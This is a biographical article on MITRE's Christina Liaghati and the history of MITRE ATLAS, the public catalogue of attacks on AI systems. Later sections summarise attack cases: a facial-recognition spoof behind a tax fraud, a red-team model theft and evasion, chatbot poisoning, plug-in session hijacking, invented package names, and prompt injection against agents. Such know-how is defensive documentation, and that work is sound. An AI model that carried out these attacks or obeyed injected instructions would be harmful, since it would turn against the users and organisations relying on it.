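# Christina Liaghati: career at MITRE and leadership of ATLAS

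## What was Christina Liaghati's path to AI work at MITRE?

Christina Liaghati is a physicist and systems engineer who has led MITRE ATLAS, a free public catalogue of the ways attackers exploit artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Her employer, MITRE, is a US not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government and advises its agencies. Liaghati trained in physics, worked at the defence contractor Raytheon, moved to MITRE around 2016 and finished a doctorate in systems engineering while working there. She came to security later, through questions that government agencies were bringing to MITRE. Nearly all public information about these years comes from MITRE or from Liaghati's own interviews, and there is little about the years before 2020.

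### MITRE, its sponsors and ATLAS

MITRE dates from 1958 and, according to its *Our Story*, operates six of the 42 federally funded research and development centres. These centres work for the government, and the law bars them from manufacturing products or competing directly with industry, according to a fact sheet from MITRE (2025). MITRE uses the word "sponsor" for a government agency that funds and directs the work. The Department of Defense sponsors one of the six centres and the Federal Aviation Administration another. MITRE's engineers therefore work on problems brought by agencies, which can be from very different parts of government.

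MITRE's best-known computer security product is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. It sorts that behaviour into tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage of an attack, such as getting into the network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, applies the same scheme to AI-enabled systems, in which one or more parts use AI. Its entries are based on attacks observed in the real world and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. MITRE describes the two catalogues as complementary, since an attack on an AI-enabled system usually also passes through ordinary computers.

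Liaghati explained ATLAS to two interviewers in 2023 with the same example, a theft from the tax authority in Shanghai. She gave the fuller version on The Secure Developer podcast, in the episode *The Need For Diverse Perspectives In AI Security With Dr. Christina Liaghati*. Two people bought headshots and matching personal data on the black market and turned the headshots into crude videos of the faces blinking, opening their mouths and turning slightly. They then logged in to the tax system with cheap phones that submitted the video in place of the front camera's picture, and the facial recognition check accepted it. Once inside, they filed fraudulent invoices and took $77 million over two and a half years. In ATLAS, getting past the identity check is a tactic, substituting the camera feed is a technique, and an entry that breaks down an attack like this is a case study. Liaghati's point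 was that the thieves had not needed to do anything clever to the AI model. The tax authority had relied on it to catch a kind of fraud that its designers had not prepared it for.

### Physics, then systems engineering

Liaghati earned a bachelor's and then a master's degree in physics at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Her doctorate in systems engineering is from George Washington University, as MITRE (2025) reported when she was named to the Federal 100, an annual list of people who have improved government technology. GW Engineering's *Alumna Christina Liaghati Named 2025 Fed100 Honoree* (2025) dates the doctorate to 2021. The years of her physics degrees are not on public record.

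Liaghati's research was in systems engineering, the design of large systems whose many parts have to work together, and it concerned the people who use those systems. In *A method for the inclusion of human factors in system design*, published in December 2020 with Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani of George Washington University, Liaghati (2020) argued that design teams consider human users too late. Problems then surface near the end of a project, often after the system is in service, and are expensive and slow to repair. Engineers already write use cases early in a project, each a short description of how an outside actor, human or machine, uses the system to get something done. The article proposes attaching measurements of human performance to the use cases at that stage. Some of these measurements come from GOMS models, which break a task into goals, elementary operations, methods,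 and rules for choosing between methods. Designers can then quantify human performance before the system is built.

Her dissertation, *Development of an Architecture Framework for the Inclusion of Human Factors* (2021), extended the idea from a single method to a framework. An architecture framework is an agreed set of views of a system, each drawn for people with a particular concern, just as a building has separate plans for its wiring and its plumbing. Existing frameworks served engineers, and Liaghati's added views for human factors. She fitted these views to model-based systems engineering, in which a team keeps its design in linked models instead of documents. She tested the framework on an example system named Watchful Phantom, which linked a remotely piloted surveillance aircraft with an analyst on the ground and a ground team that would intercept whatever the analyst found.

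AI security appears in neither abstract, although the article uses the term "intelligent systems". On the podcast in 2023, Liaghati complained of organisations that call in security staff just before launch and expect them to fix the system. She said that many weaknesses in AI models cannot be fixed with a patch, and that the team may have to return to the design stage and retrain the model. She wanted psychologists and human-centred design teams involved from the start. Liaghati did not connect these views with her doctoral research, but they are nearly the same as the argument of the 2020 article, applied to AI models.

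### From Raytheon to MITRE

The journal article lists Liaghati under both George Washington University and MITRE, which puts her at the company by the end of 2020. The only evidence for when she joined is her own round numbers, from two 2023 interviews. She told the podcast's host that she had been at MITRE for seven years, and at Raytheon before that. DefenseScoop's interview, *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’*, also dates her arrival to about seven years earlier. That puts it in 2016, give or take a year.

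There is no public record of Liaghati's job at Raytheon or her first posts at MITRE. She told The Secure Developer that she had spent ten years supporting government sponsors, on matters from healthcare to national security. That is longer than her time at MITRE, so she was probably including government work at Raytheon, though she may have been rounding.

Comparing the two employers, Liaghati said she valued MITRE's position between government and industry, which let her consider a problem as a whole. At a company like Raytheon, she suggested, an engineer sees one aspect of the mission, or the area in which the company happens to be developing tools. The host, Simon Maple of the security vendor Snyk, agreed, saying that vendors tend to talk about whichever part of a problem their tool fixes. Liaghati described herself as "the biggest commercial that you will ever hear" for MITRE, so her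 praise of it should be discounted somewhat. Still, she missed concentrating on the development of one particular system, and found it "honestly daunting" to move from a single tool to a problem facing an entire international community.

She added that MITRE does not compete with industry in building tools, and that it needs the companies that build them because it cannot develop everything itself. She presented this as a matter of outlook, but the law also bars the federally funded centres from competing with industry. This helps explain why rival companies will meet with MITRE staff, since telling MITRE about a weakness does not reveal it to a competitor.

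### How sponsors' questions led to AI security

Asked on the podcast why she chose to work in security, Liaghati said the choice came mostly from conversations with sponsors. She said she looks for whatever is causing people the most trouble, which had meant "taking on different roles that other folks don't necessarily want to do" or working on a problem that she expected to grow but few people yet understood.

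Liaghati says most of the sponsors she dealt with had begun to ask how they could use AI-enabled systems with some assurance that the systems would behave. MITRE calls this work AI assurance, which means showing that an AI-enabled system is secure, safe, reliable and fair enough for its intended use. She dates MITRE's increased effort on AI security to around 2017 or 2018. The more its staff examined AI models, the more brittle the models looked, so the company gave the subject a higher priority. A conversation with one sponsor led to a collaboration with Microsoft and about a dozen other organisations, which produced the first version of ATLAS in 2020. AI security has been Liaghati's main technical work since then.

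Liaghati was already working on attacks against machine learning when her article on human factors appeared in December 2020, so she moved into AI work in the middle of her doctorate.

Liaghati stayed with the subject because it reminded her of the early internet. Engineers had connected computers before thinking about attackers, and changed their habits only after some spectacular failures. She thought that organisations adding AI to their systems were repeating the mistake, but that they still had a "proactive window" in which to correct it. She told DefenseScoop that the stakes had risen because AI had spread from recommending films and filtering photographs to systems with serious consequences, including government systems. She was arguing for the importance of her own field, in the year when ChatGPT had suddenly brought it an audience. Still, the attacks she cited were real and mostly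 simple, which supports her view that defenders had neglected basic security.

### Running operations in the AI centre

In these years Liaghati worked in MITRE's AI and Autonomy Innovation Center. MITRE's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy Innovation Center* lists the centre's areas of work, including AI assurance, the testing of AI systems, language technology, robotics and human-machine teaming. An undated MITRE job advertisement puts its staff at 200 and growing. Liaghati was the centre's operations manager in 2021, and by 2023 her title was AI strategy execution and operations manager. The date she joined the centre is not public.

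The longer title is opaque, and MITRE has not published a description of the post. In a company, "operations" usually means managing a unit's people, money and schedules from day to day, while "strategy execution" means turning a director's plans into actual projects. Liaghati's description of what attracted her fits that reading. In a 2023 profile in SC Media, a computer security trade magazine, she described the appeal of taking "someone's really cool vision" and helping that person execute it. She said the people were what got her involved.

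The job was also technical. According to the same profile, she led scientists and engineers working on AI assurance and oversaw ATLAS, and she told the podcast's listeners that she could still get "very technically crunchy" when she wanted to. She evidently had a lot of clerical work as well. When Maple asked which part of her job she would most like to give to AI, she chose email and admitted she had given up trying to keep up with all of it.

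A post like this puts her close to the work and to the people who make decisions about it, but it can make it hard for outsiders to tell what she contributed herself.

### Mikel Rodriguez

The centre's director was Mikel Rodriguez, a computer vision researcher with a doctorate from the University of Central Florida who had held a postdoctoral fellowship in Paris. He had earlier directed MITRE's machine learning research, according to RSA Conference's *Dr. Mikel Rodriguez*. He was also the founding technical architect of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying computer vision to military imagery. While running the centre, he also led the Defense Department's AI Red Team, according to UT Austin's *Mikel Rodriguez*. Rodriguez counts himself among the creators of ATLAS on his own website. The vision Liaghati spoke of executing was presumably at least partly his, though she did not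 name him in that remark.

Liaghati told SC Media that Rodriguez had been a strong advocate for her, "very deliberately helping folks understand my potential" and her ability to handle the responsibilities he was giving her. She said people had often taken her for his administrative assistant and asked her to schedule meetings, unaware that she had a doctorate in systems engineering and was there for the technical work. If the detail about the doctorate is exact, some of this happened in 2021 or later, when she was already running the centre's operations. SC Media gives Rodriguez's first name as "Miguel", which it inserted in brackets.

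He told other people what she was in charge of. Liaghati does the same when she introduces a woman on her team, stating the woman's responsibilities along with her name. The account of his support is hers alone, and she gave it while both the centre and ATLAS were doing well. But it is specific, and it fits a job title that could easily have misled a visitor.

Rodriguez later left MITRE for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; the date is not public. There he co-founded and led a team working on the secure deployment of the most advanced AI systems, and was on the core team of Project Gemini, which built Google's main family of models. According to a 2026 speaker biography, ORNL's *Mikel Rodriguez PhD*, he also led the red teaming of Gemini and the tests of how far it could help with cyberattacks. On July 30, 2025, MITRE (2025) announced his return as a MITRE Fellow, its highest technical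 recognition, and by 2026 his title was AI Fellow. By the time he returned, Liaghati was managing her own department.

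## How did MITRE ATLAS begin, and how did Liaghati come to lead it?

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a joint project of MITRE and Microsoft. Liaghati was one of four MITRE employees on its first list of contributors, but Mikel Rodriguez and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft represented it in public. She was leading it by 2023, though no public source gives the date she took charge. Accounts of who founded ATLAS differ in emphasis.

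### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

Liaghati said on The Secure Developer that a sponsor's conversation with MITRE "several years back" led to the work with Microsoft, but she did not name the sponsor or give a more precise date. Neither MITRE nor Microsoft mentioned a sponsor when they announced the matrix, and Microsoft had its own reasons for wanting the matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported a notable rise over four years in attacks on commercial machine learning (ML) systems, meaning AI that learns from data. It also reported that 25 of the 28 businesses Microsoft surveyed lacked the right tools to secure such systems. Bill Eidson's 2021 article for MITRE's website, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, gave the share as 89 percent of organisations, which makes the survey sound larger than it was.

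Liaghati's account and Microsoft's can both be true, but it is unclear which organisation approached the other. When Eidson interviewed a MITRE executive for the launch, he asked why MITRE had decided to "join" the initiative. This might mean that Microsoft had started it, but one word in an interviewer's question is weak evidence.

A draft of the matrix existed by 29 September 2020, and the partners released it on 22 October. Its subject, adversarial ML, is the study of attacks on machine learning systems. MITRE named eleven collaborators besides Microsoft. Seven were companies: Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Deep Instinct and Two Six Labs. The others were the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

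Charles Clancy, the executive Eidson interviewed, ran MITRE Labs. He argued that companies would share information about real attacks only through a neutral party they trusted to protect their privacy, and he pointed to MITRE's experience with a similar scheme for aviation safety data. Clancy thought people often overstated the risks of AI, and he repeated a power industry saying that squirrels are the most dangerous adversaries of the electric grid.

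In the same interview, Rodriguez wanted the matrix to stick to real threats, because anyone who tried to imagine every possible vulnerability would "never get anywhere". He also compared AI with the early internet, as Liaghati did in 2023, so this was probably a common argument in the centre.

MITRE warned users that the first version of the matrix did not rank risks and did not yet prescribe definitive defences. The contributors asked for corrections and planned a workshop for early 2021 with the AI Village, a group at the hacker convention DEF CON.

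### Version 2.0 and the new name

In spring 2021 MITRE and Microsoft released version 2.0 and renamed the matrix ATLAS. Cardiff University, which had worked on the first version, contributed again. The new partners included the security companies McAfee and Palo Alto Networks and the AI company Citadel AI. Eidson counted 16 organisations besides MITRE and Microsoft. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, dates the first release of ATLAS to June 2021, which could still be spring.

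Liaghati told Eidson that the name changed because, as the matrix matured, "we knew it needed a stronger name to foster even more community adoption". The old name was also long and unclear to people who didn't know what adversarial ML was, though she did not mention either problem. Version 2.0 was interactive, with links between the matrix and the case studies, and added several case studies from the partners who had just joined.

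MITRE's executives were then presenting ATLAS partly as a matter of national competition. Clancy told Eidson that adversaries who stole or copied valuable AI systems could catch up at a fraction of the cost. Jonathan Broadbent, a solutions architect in the AI centre, described a related project to "watermark" AI systems, which discourages theft by identifying the owner. In later interviews, Liaghati gave much more ordinary examples, mostly of organisations that had carelessly connected a model to their other systems.

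### How the catalogue works

ATLAS is laid out as a table, with a column for each tactic and its techniques listed underneath. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two apply only to AI. "AI Model Access" means gaining some way to use or study a model, which may be as simple as using a product that contains it. "AI Attack Staging" means preparing an attack on the model, for example by training a similar model to practise on or by corrupting the data the target learns from.

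The draft of MITRE's first matrix, the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), also combined new and existing techniques, with those specific to machine learning in orange and those taken directly from ATT&CK in white.

Microsoft's stated reason for copying ATT&CK was that it regarded machine learning security as a job for the analysts who already defended corporate networks, and did not want them to have to learn a new framework. Many of them already knew ATT&CK. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, a survey published that October by the University of California, Berkeley and McAfee found that more than 80 percent of companies used it. Microsoft had also found that security analysts generally thought of attacks on machine learning as a future problem, and a familiar format might help to change their minds. Liaghati gave the same explanation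 on the podcast, saying that the team had deliberately designed tools that security staff would recognise.

A further, technical reason was that a list of weaknesses in models would miss the connections between methods of attack. Microsoft had found that attackers combine ordinary methods, such as deceptive emails, with methods aimed at the model. It had also found that stealing a model is often a step towards fooling it, since a thief can use the copy to find inputs that the original will get wrong.

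In an early case study, Microsoft's red team combined the two kinds of method to try to disrupt one of the company's own cloud services. The team researched the model behind the service, entered the network with a valid account and copied the model and its training data. It then prepared inputs that the model would misread and used them against the live service. An analyst who knew ATT&CK would recognise the break-in and the theft, but would need the new entries for the rest.

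The format describes only what attackers do, so it leaves out models that treat people unfairly when no one has interfered with them, even though MITRE counts fairness as part of AI assurance.

Each case study names the attacker and the target, if known, then lists the steps in order, with a tactic and a technique for each. MITRE classes each case as an "incident" or an "exercise" (a test or demonstration). Seven of the case studies now in ATLAS date from 23 October 2020, the day after the release, and five of those are exercises. In one of the two incidents, a security researcher got into the private code of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, through a misconfigured server. The other was an attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users sent it abusive messages until it became abusive too, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

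Microsoft had promised a framework "grounded in real attacks". Of these seven attacks, only the one on Tay was plainly hostile, but most worked on actual products, and the phrase is more accurate if that is what "real" means.

ATLAS now also lists mitigations, which are measures that can stop a technique from succeeding, such as limiting how much computing a single request can use. Liaghati said on the podcast in 2023 that the team had published its first page of mitigations about six months earlier, and called this work "still very much under development". So for more than two years, ATLAS contained a good deal about attacks but little about how to defend against them.

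### The Shanghai tax fraud

The tax fraud in Shanghai that Liaghati used as her example in 2023 was not among the first case studies. MITRE's entry on it dates from 3 December 2020. MITRE credits the security team of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, with reporting the case, and divides the fraud into eight steps under five tactics.

| Tactic | The attackers' aim | What happened in Shanghai |
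|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information | They obtained photographs and personal data of real people |
| Resource Development | Acquire what the attack needs | They set up accounts and got equipment and software |
| AI Model Access | Reach the model | They presented a video to the facial recognition service |
| Initial Access | Get into the system | The service accepted the video, and they entered under other people's identities |
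| Impact | Achieve the purpose of the attack | They issued fraudulent invoices |

Four of the eight steps fall under Resource Development, and only two involve the model directly, so a defender could intervene at several points besides the facial recognition. For instance, the tax office could have looked harder at new accounts, or at a company that suddenly issued many invoices.

It is uncertain whether the pair stole $77 million. Liaghati said they did, and a 2023 MITRE fact sheet described the amount as losses. However, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that Shanghai prosecutors gave 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, as the value of the fake invoices the group issued to clients through a shell company. An invoice's value is not the same as what a fraudster makes from it, and there is no public figure for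 what the two people kept or what the tax authority lost.

Liaghati's main conclusion, she said on the podcast, is that in many real attacks "the models are performing as designed", and the weakness comes from the naive way organisations build them into existing systems.

This slightly understates the model's part in the Shanghai case. The facial recognition service was supposed to verify that a live person was in front of the camera, and it failed. Liaghati said the crude videos were enough to fool it. But a better model would have been only one remedy, and perhaps not the best, since the system also relied on the user's own phone to supply a genuine image.

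Her other, clearer example on the podcast was MathGPT, a website that answered mathematical questions by having a language model pass them to a program that ran code. A friendly hacker gave it a calculation that never ended, and the site was down for a couple of days. The language model had done what the user asked, but nobody had set a limit in the connection between the model and the program.

The Clearview case also fits, because the researcher got in through a server setting without having to deceive the facial recognition. Tay does not fit so well, since its attackers changed what the model learned. Neither does a case that MITRE added on the same day as the Shanghai fraud, in which someone corrupted the data that security companies were using by sending large numbers of altered ransomware samples to a virus-sharing service. Liaghati claimed only that her conclusion held in "a lot of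 cases." Attacks that subtly corrupt a model are also harder to notice than a large tax fraud, so a catalogue that depends on reports may contain too few of them.

### Who founded ATLAS?

When Liaghati was named to the Federal 100 in 2025, MITRE said that she "co-founded and leads" ATLAS. Rodriguez writes on his website that he "co-created" it. Both claims can be true, since neither excludes other founders. But people tend to describe careers generously in award announcements and on personal websites, so the documents from 2020 are better evidence.

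MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* originally listed 42 contributors. Four are from MITRE: Rodriguez, Liaghati, Keith Manville and Michael Krumdick, in that order. Twenty are from Microsoft, beginning with Siva Kumar. The list is not alphabetical, and MITRE does not explain the order, which may reflect how much each person did or their seniority. The page gives email addresses for Siva Kumar and Rodriguez for private questions.

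Those two men were also more prominent in the publicity of the time. Microsoft's announcement quotes Rodriguez for MITRE and does not mention Liaghati. MITRE interviewed Clancy and Rodriguez for its own announcement. Rodriguez and Siva Kumar led the session on the matrix at the 2021 RSA Conference, a large computer security meeting.

Liaghati's first known public comment on the project was about its new name, in Eidson's 2021 article. Eidson introduced her as operations manager of the AI centre and mentioned no ATLAS title, but her use of "we" suggests that she had a part in the decision. Two years later, DefenseScoop reported that "she and the MITRE team" had begun building the matrix with Microsoft and about a dozen other companies. That wording suggests that she led the team, but the article was based on an interview with her.

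Liaghati can fairly be called a co-founder of ATLAS if that means she belonged to the small MITRE group that produced the first version. The evidence does not support calling her the founder, or the project's leader in 2020. It also does not show what she did on the first version, such as whether she wrote entries, organised the partners or did both. The term "co-founder" should also cover people outside MITRE, and Siva Kumar has at least as strong a claim to it as anyone.

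### The early collaborators

The RSA programme listed Siva Kumar as a "Data Cowboy" at Microsoft, with a second affiliation at Harvard. Eidson gave his title as principal lead for trustworthy machine learning at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The Azure team tests the security of the company's most important machine learning systems. Siva Kumar told Eidson that Microsoft had automated parts of ATLAS with a tool it had recently made public, and was using it to check its own systems continuously. Microsoft was thus a large and demanding user of ATLAS from the start, with experience of attacking real products.

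At MITRE, Manville went on to chair a NATO team with Liaghati in 2023. Little public information exists about Krumdick's part beyond his name on the list. Broadbent was not on the original list, but he appears on a later one that credits 28 MITRE staff and opens with the same four people in the same order. MITRE's red team contributed one of the first case studies, a test in which it deceived a commercial face identification service, but the entry does not name the testers.

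### When Liaghati became the lead

Liaghati became the leader of ATLAS at some point between Eidson's article in 2021 and the interviews of 2023. On the podcast that year, she said that ATLAS and AI security had been her main technical focus since the launch, "which is why I actually lead ATLAS now". Her "now" implies that she had not always led it. SC Media's *MITRE’s Christina Liaghati empowering women leaders in the pursuit of ethical AI* (2023) likewise says that she "now oversees" the project. HiddenLayer quotes her speaking for ATLAS as MITRE's "AI Strategy Execution Manager", a title that falls between her titles of 2021 and 2023, but its article does not date the quotation.

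Her explanation makes clear why she was a natural choice, but not who chose her. She had been with the project since its first version and stayed as it grew from eleven outside partners to sixteen. Keeping that many organisations involved takes a lot of coordination, and she was already running the centre's operations. Rodriguez, who by her account was deliberately giving her responsibilities, may well have given her this one, but neither has said so publicly. Because the date of his move to Google DeepMind is not public, it is unclear whether Liaghati took over ATLAS when he left or was already leading it while she worked for him.

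## What has Liaghati done as head of ATLAS, and what is her role now?

As head of ATLAS, Liaghati has worked with Microsoft on tools for testing AI-enabled systems, led a NATO team on threats to AI, and helped set up a scheme for reporting AI incidents confidentially. By 2024 she also managed a MITRE department of more than 50 people. She was still at MITRE in September 2025, when she gave a talk on ATLAS. No known source from 2026 gives her job title.

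### Arsenal and other work with Microsoft

Caldera is MITRE's platform for rehearsing attacks on computer networks. A security team chooses an adversary profile, a series of steps that imitates a particular attacker, and Caldera carries out the steps automatically. Attacks on an AI model are harder to rehearse, because they usually require some knowledge of machine learning.

In March 2023 MITRE (2023) and Microsoft released Arsenal, a plug-in that adds attacks on machine learning to Caldera. It takes them from Counterfit, Microsoft's library of automated attacks, and organises them by the tactics and techniques in ATLAS. Clancy said that other automated tools were better suited to research on a model's specific weaknesses than to threats against a model inside a company's network.

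Liaghati saw Arsenal as a way for organisations to start testing their AI without a full red team. She told The Secure Developer that Microsoft and Google had experienced teams, but that big companies in other industries, such as Walmart, were more likely to hire specialists or try open-source tools. She also said Arsenal was at a fairly early stage, and that her team had wanted to release it as fast as possible. It started with only a few adversary profiles.

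What she personally did on Arsenal is unclear. SC Media credited "her team". MITRE's announcement quotes Clancy and Siva Kumar, and includes a photograph of Liaghati testing the tool with her colleague Tabitha Colter.

That November, MITRE (2023) announced an update of ATLAS for generative AI, again with Microsoft. The new case studies included MathGPT, which Liaghati was already using as an example. In another, a malicious website could take over a user's ChatGPT session through a plug-in and copy the conversation. The announcement quotes Ozgur Eris as managing director of the AI centre, so Rodriguez had probably stopped running it by then.

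### The NATO team

In March 2023, Liaghati and Keith Manville, who had both worked on the first version of ATLAS, began leading a NATO exploratory team on threats to AI-enabled systems. In such a team, specialists study a subject for a year and recommend further work. Tien Pham, another MITRE employee and a member at large of the NATO panel that oversees exploratory teams, had helped propose this one the year before, according to Trifiletti in *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*. The proposal needed support from two member nations. More than ten nations and NATO bodies supported this team and a second one, also led by MITRE staff, on helping NATO adopt AI.

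Liaghati built the team around the ATLAS community. Its members compared some of NATO's uses of AI with past attacks on industry or government systems, she told DefenseScoop. They met often on Zoom and at least twice a year in person.

Liaghati hoped to move from security to the broader question of when people should trust an AI-enabled system. Her example was a military officer who has AI tools to help make a decision but goes back to older methods because he or she doesn't fully understand the tools. She wanted the team's work to help such an officer assess the risks.

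NATO intended to use the findings when it updated its AI strategy. The available accounts date from the team's first year, so they are mostly about plans, at least one of which succeeded. Liaghati had hoped that the team would develop into a research task group, a more formal body that lasts about three years, and NATO launched one in May 2024, according to slides by Liaghati and Baker (2024). The slides do not name its leaders.

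### Secure AI and incident sharing

One of the NATO team's first priorities was to find better ways to share information about threats, including between large companies. Liaghati told DefenseScoop that executives at Microsoft and Google had described the problem to her. A company's red team may find a serious flaw in its own system that probably affects a competitor's too, but the company cannot just call the competitor and explain. Part of the difficulty is the risk to reputation, and she later told IT Brew (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024) that removing names from reports would let organisations share them without that worry. Clancy had argued for a neutral go-between in 2020, before Liaghati led ATLAS.

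MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing on 2 October 2024 (MITRE, 2024). The scheme came out of Secure AI, a project that the ATLAS team and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense had begun on 11 June. The Center is a part of MITRE in which member companies pay for security research and make the results public. In *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, Sundar (2024) called Secure AI the Center's most collaborative project to date.

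*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists fifteen companies and groups that took part, including Microsoft, Intel, the security companies CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and several banks. MITRE's launch announcement also includes the Cloud Security Alliance, for a total of sixteen.

Anyone can use a form on a public website to report an attack on an AI-enabled system or an accident involving one. The team wanted reports to record which AI components and users the incident affected, who the attacker was and how the organisation noticed it. It based the reports on STIX, a standard for exchanging information about threats. Liaghati told IT Brew that the form had few required fields, to make reporting easier.

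MITRE keeps the reports in a protected database under a data-sharing agreement. It removes identifying details before passing the information to a trusted group. Organisations that submit a report become candidates for that group, which gives them a reason to contribute. MITRE also planned to combine the reports to show which kinds of incident were becoming more common, although the dashboard in the December 2024 slides was still a concept.

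The scheme could let Microsoft warn Google without a phone call. It also covers the situation the executives had described, because Liaghati and Baker invited companies to submit successful red-team exercises as well as incidents. But a report may need a lot of technical detail to be useful, and that detail could reveal whose product it is about. MITRE's announcements do not give the number of reports received, so it is unclear how much competitors have shared with each other this way.

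The scheme also accepts reports of accidents, so it can cover failures that ATLAS leaves out. MITRE said in 2023 that its work on incident sharing would extend to fairness, reliability and other parts of AI assurance.

A bill then before Congress would have required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to add AI vulnerabilities to its national database and to study the need for voluntary reporting of AI incidents. Liaghati welcomed the bill and thought several schemes could coexist.

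Secure AI also added new attacks to the catalogue. One case study, ShadowRay, concerns Ray, a program for running AI work on many computers at once. Part of Ray accepted jobs without checking who had sent them. Security scans did not include this opening because of a dispute over whether it was a fault or a feature. For seven months, unknown attackers used it to steal information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Colter and colleagues put the estimated cost to users at almost $1 billion, while Liaghati and Baker put it at more than $1 billion. The attackers did not have to deceive an AI model, which fits Liaghati's view of most real attacks.

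Other additions do depend on how models behave. Chatbots sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can find out which names a chatbot tends to invent, publish malicious software under one of them, and wait for people to install it. The partners also proposed defences. Intel, for example, argued for logging who uses a model so that defenders can spot an attack.

Liaghati reported these results with Colter, Shiri Bendelac, Lily Wong and Manville. In December 2024 she presented the project in a webinar with Jon Baker, director of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The Center's *Secure AI Webinar* (2024) lists her as "MITRE ATLAS Lead".

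### The size of the community

In 2023 Trifiletti and DefenseScoop both put the ATLAS community at more than 80 organisations. Later that year Liaghati told The Secure Developer that it had over 100, and in November MITRE wrote of "well over 100". The slides of December 2024 list more than 150.

These figures may measure different things. Trifiletti's 80 had helped to shape ATLAS, and Liaghati described her 100 as "really mature and thinking about AI security". The 150 in the slides were "engaged" in ATLAS and using its tools, which could include organisations that had never contributed. Two months later, MITRE credited Liaghati with leading collaborations with more than 150 organisations, which sounds like a closer relationship. The community probably grew, since interest in AI security rose sharply in those years, but how much is unclear from these figures.

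### The Trustworthy and Secure AI Department

Liaghati still held her operations post in MITRE's AI centre during 2023, and by October 2024 she was manager of its Trustworthy and Secure AI Department. The Australian Cyber Conference's *Christina Liaghati* (2024) says she led more than 50 scientists and engineers there, as well as ATLAS. The notes to Resilient Cyber's podcast episode *S6E30* give the number as 55.

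Her colleague Wong is the software lead for ATLAS and chief engineer of a MITRE software group, according to Foundry's *Lily Wong*. Colter appears with Liaghati in the photographs for both 2023 announcements with Microsoft and is the first-listed author of the Secure AI results. On The Secure Developer, Liaghati described "a little bit of a squad" of women at MITRE who gave talks with her at conferences for women in cybersecurity.

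MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia, in March 2024 (MITRE, 2024). Government agencies can bring an AI-enabled system there to find out what might go wrong with it. The staff attack the system, evaluate language models and run experiments with human users, and they can rearrange the rooms to resemble a particular mission. Agencies can also use the lab earlier, when deciding what to require of a new system. Clancy hoped the lab would be a blueprint for a national network.

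MITRE later wrote that Liaghati "spearheaded the physical build-out" of the lab, but Stars and Stripes (2024) reported at the opening that Miles Thompson, a robotics engineer, would head it. The lab's experiments with human users are close to the subject of her doctorate, though MITRE does not make the connection.

She also worked with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's computer systems. In June 2024 CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through how they would each respond to an imaginary emergency. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, responding to a simulated attack involving an AI-enabled system and practising how to share information about it.

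MITRE says only that Liaghati "contributed her expertise" to CISA's work on AI. On Resilient Cyber, she discussed the lessons of the tabletop exercises, including the resulting playbooks, so she probably took part in at least one exercise.

### Awards

SC Media named Liaghati one of its "Women to Watch" in 2023, and she helped judge the candidates the following year. In February 2025 the publisher GovExec named her to the Federal 100. MITRE's announcement cited her collaborations through ATLAS, the incident-sharing scheme, the lab and the work with CISA.

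The same announcement mentions a 2024 industry award for ATLAS and says that people have called ATLAS the "de facto Rosetta Stone" of AI security. It does not name them, but Siva Kumar had used the phrase in MITRE's November 2023 announcement. He was one of the creators of ATLAS, so he was not a neutral judge. A bipartisan House task force on AI highlighted ATLAS in a December 2024 report, which is a better sign of its standing.

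### ATLAS in 2026

In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, Sundar (2025) announced a second phase of Secure AI in May 2025. The plan was to extend the catalogue, speed up incident sharing, produce reproducible vulnerability reports, and write playbooks for imitating attacks on AI.

A year later, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies and over 10 mitigations. Many of the additions concern language models and agents, which are AI systems that act without a person approving each action. ATLAS now has monthly releases, whereas the 2024 slides described a major update twice a year. Users can also filter the techniques by how well established they are.

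Sixteen organisations supported this phase, including ten of the original fifteen. Membership of the Center costs money, so their continued support suggests that they found the work useful. Progress on imitating attacks has been slower. Three years after Arsenal, the team had written its first scenarios for attacks on company chatbots but was still planning to add them to Caldera.

The project also developed a quicker way of responding to new incidents. MITRE first used it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's accounts and files. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an analysis of four cases that security researchers had found or demonstrated, the latest of them six days old. In the first, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, with passwords and other credentials for the services connected to them. Another involved a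 malicious add-on, and in the other two an attacker could take control through a web page.

MITRE combined the steps of the four cases in a single graph to see which techniques recurred. The common ones included prompt injection (inserting instructions into text that the model reads) and changing the agent's settings. Blocking one of these may stop several different attacks. MITRE counted seven new techniques, and it was still looking for defences against some of the techniques it listed. It concluded that the most dangerous attacks on such agents may exploit trust and configuration more than low-level bugs.

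### Her present role

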